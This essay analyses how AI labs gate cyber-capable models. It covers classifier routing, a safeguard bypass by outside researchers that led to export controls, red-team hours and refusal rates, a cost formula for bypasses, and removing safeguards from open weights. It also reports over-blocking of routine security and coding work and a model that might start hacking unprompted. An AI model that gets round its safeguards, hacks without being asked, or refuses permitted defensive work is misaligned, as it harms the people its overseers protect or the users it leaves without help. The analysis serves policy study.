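On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and partners in Project Glasswing, who already had Mythos Preview, got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. If they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, which somebody could then release without safeguards.

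Anthropic cited attackers' costs in its explanation, saying that such models could make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit". It wanted to give the public everything else the model could do, and accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests. The safeguards cover reconnaissance and moving through a network as well as exploit-writing, because the model is also good at those stages of an attack.

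Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and write a demonstration exploit for one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

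Anthropic argued that the bypass hadn't given anyone a new ability. In its tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. If those tests are right, C₁ was no lower than C₀ for this work, and safeguards had nothing to protect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare the results with what other models could do.

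Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. By Anthropic's own account, attackers could already use weaker models to do what the classifier was meant to stop. The change therefore did little to raise attackers' costs, though it may have been worthwhile as a way to get the controls lifted.

Fable 5 at first sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later switched them to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has also tried to measure how much time the model saves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The cost rule depends on estimates like these. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some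 of the saved time would have gone into plans that don't work.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

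OpenAI started from what Astra could do, while Anthropic had put more emphasis on cost, but the practical result was similar. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said the model could help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards.

In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model that has extra training in security work and refuses fewer requests. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine.

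OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in its Daybreak Red programme, which covers simulated attacks, and planned to include all Red customers within weeks. Its Daybreak Blue programme covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. The division between the programmes roughly matches the one between exploiting flaws and finding them. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber safeguards.

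### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its next model for six weeks. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to detect misuse did not yet meet the standard Anthropic wants for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it improved monitoring, partly because a model might start hacking without anyone asking it to. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

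In the procedure's terms, Anthropic judged that s was still too low. Open substitutes probably don't undermine the delay much. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, so a new model should still be ahead of them after six weeks. A six-month delay would be harder to justify on these grounds, because attackers might have an open substitute by the time it ended.

### How much cost safeguards add

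Anthropic doesn't claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. It wants any general way around them to be so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop the attacker before the method spreads. If a bypass costs F to develop and works for n attacks before the lab closes it, and each attack also takes extra work worth v, the safeguards add

s = F/n + v

A bypass that costs $40,000 and works for five attacks adds $8,000 to the cost of each, more than the $4,000 that safeguards had to add in the example. If it works for 100 attacks, it adds only $400. Fast detection limits how many attacks a bypass works for, so it can matter as much as strong safeguards.

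Published testing hours give a rough idea of F. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers in a reward programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, one that works for a wide range of harmful tasks. If finding such a bypass takes H hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/H). That chance is below 5% when H is under about 330. So the test suggests that finding a bypass would cost these testers at least $20,000 at the $60 an hour assumed earlier for penetration testers, or about $83,000 at $250 an hour.

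Better attackers might need less time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that testing before launch, including work by the US government and AISI, totalled thousands of hours and found no universal bypass. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. An attacker who buys a bypass from someone else also pays only a share of F.

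Refusal rates are harder to turn into a cost because tries aren't independent. Someone with a universal bypass could get nearly every answer on the first try, and an average refusal rate doesn't measure how hard it is to find one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attack that needed 20 answers would take about 235 tries with Astra and 49 with Sol. The extra tries would also give OpenAI more chances to notice and close the account.

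Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate bypasses. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes someone beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort each use takes
- how easily other people can find it

These criteria correspond closely to the quantities in the formulas. The comparison with existing tools concerns C₀ − C₁, the effort per use is v, and the other two criteria help determine how many attacks share the cost of the bypass.

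The model that handles blocked requests also matters, because attackers can still use it. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs on Irregular's simulated attacks and Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%, but Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token. If both use the same number of tokens per run, a completed attack costs about 10% more with Opus 4.8. Sending blocked requests to the older model therefore adds little to the cost of attacks that both models can finish, apart from the effect of Opus 4.8's own safeguards. It adds much more when only the newer model can finish the attack.

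### What safeguards cost legitimate users

At launch, Anthropic said that safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. For people who work in security, the share is much closer to every session than to one in 20. CovertSwarm, which tests its clients' defences, wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for security work "that 5% is the job". Rob T. Lee of the training organisation SANS told CSO that in early tests Fable sent even routine incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

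The safeguards can also affect people who have nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for the 5.1 versions, in which Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong. If that is right, and users made similar requests of both versions, then most of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked must have been harmless.

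A lab can roughly estimate what a restriction costs defenders in lost time. If 10,000 security workers each lose two hours a week at $60 an hour, the loss is about $60 million over 50 weeks. This figure belongs in the estimate of what defenders gain from a release, but it leaves out the largest possible loss, which is a break-in that someone would have stopped with better help.

Vetting gives some of these people full access, but mainly those who can show a good reason for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. By early June, just over 200 companies and governments had it. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's verification programme, says vetted users can get help with work that has a clear defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. They still can't get help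 writing ransomware.

A volunteer who maintains an open-source program, or the only IT employee at a small hospital, may not have the time or paperwork to pass vetting. They still benefit when a vetted company fixes a browser they use, but nobody else will check the hospital's settings or its old custom software. If they use an open-weight model instead, they have the same tool as criminals but fewer people to run it.

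Labs have started to give defenders more support. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In November OpenAI was admitting more individual researchers to early tests of Astra for defensive work. These measures help most where they don't require an application, because a small firm can use a scanning product much more easily than it can prove it deserves unrestricted access to a model.

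### Why open weights change the calculation

Almost all of these options depend on the lab running the model itself. If removing the safeguards from downloaded weights cost $40,000, and people used the altered copy for 1,000 attacks, the removal would add only $40 to the cost of each attack. The lab couldn't close the bypass or send a dangerous request to an older model. Safeguards on open weights therefore deter only people who won't look for an altered copy or can't run one.

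Publishing a model's weights also releases all its capabilities at once. Anthropic can offer Fable to the public while blocking exploits because it checks each request. Anthropic couldn't easily leave exploit-writing out of an open version, since the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A lab should therefore base the decision to publish weights on the model's most dangerous capability. In April 2026, the estimates for exploit-writing were reason enough not to publish the weights of Mythos Preview, even though withholding its ability to write phishing emails would have achieved nothing.

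An open model from one lab changes the table for every lab. In December 2026, GLM-5.3 would be the substitute in the row for exploits, so a lab would have much less reason to restrict a model that was only as good as Mythos Preview. The case for restriction now applies to the work that GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 can do and GLM-5.3 can't, and a lab would have to measure that difference again when the next open model came out.
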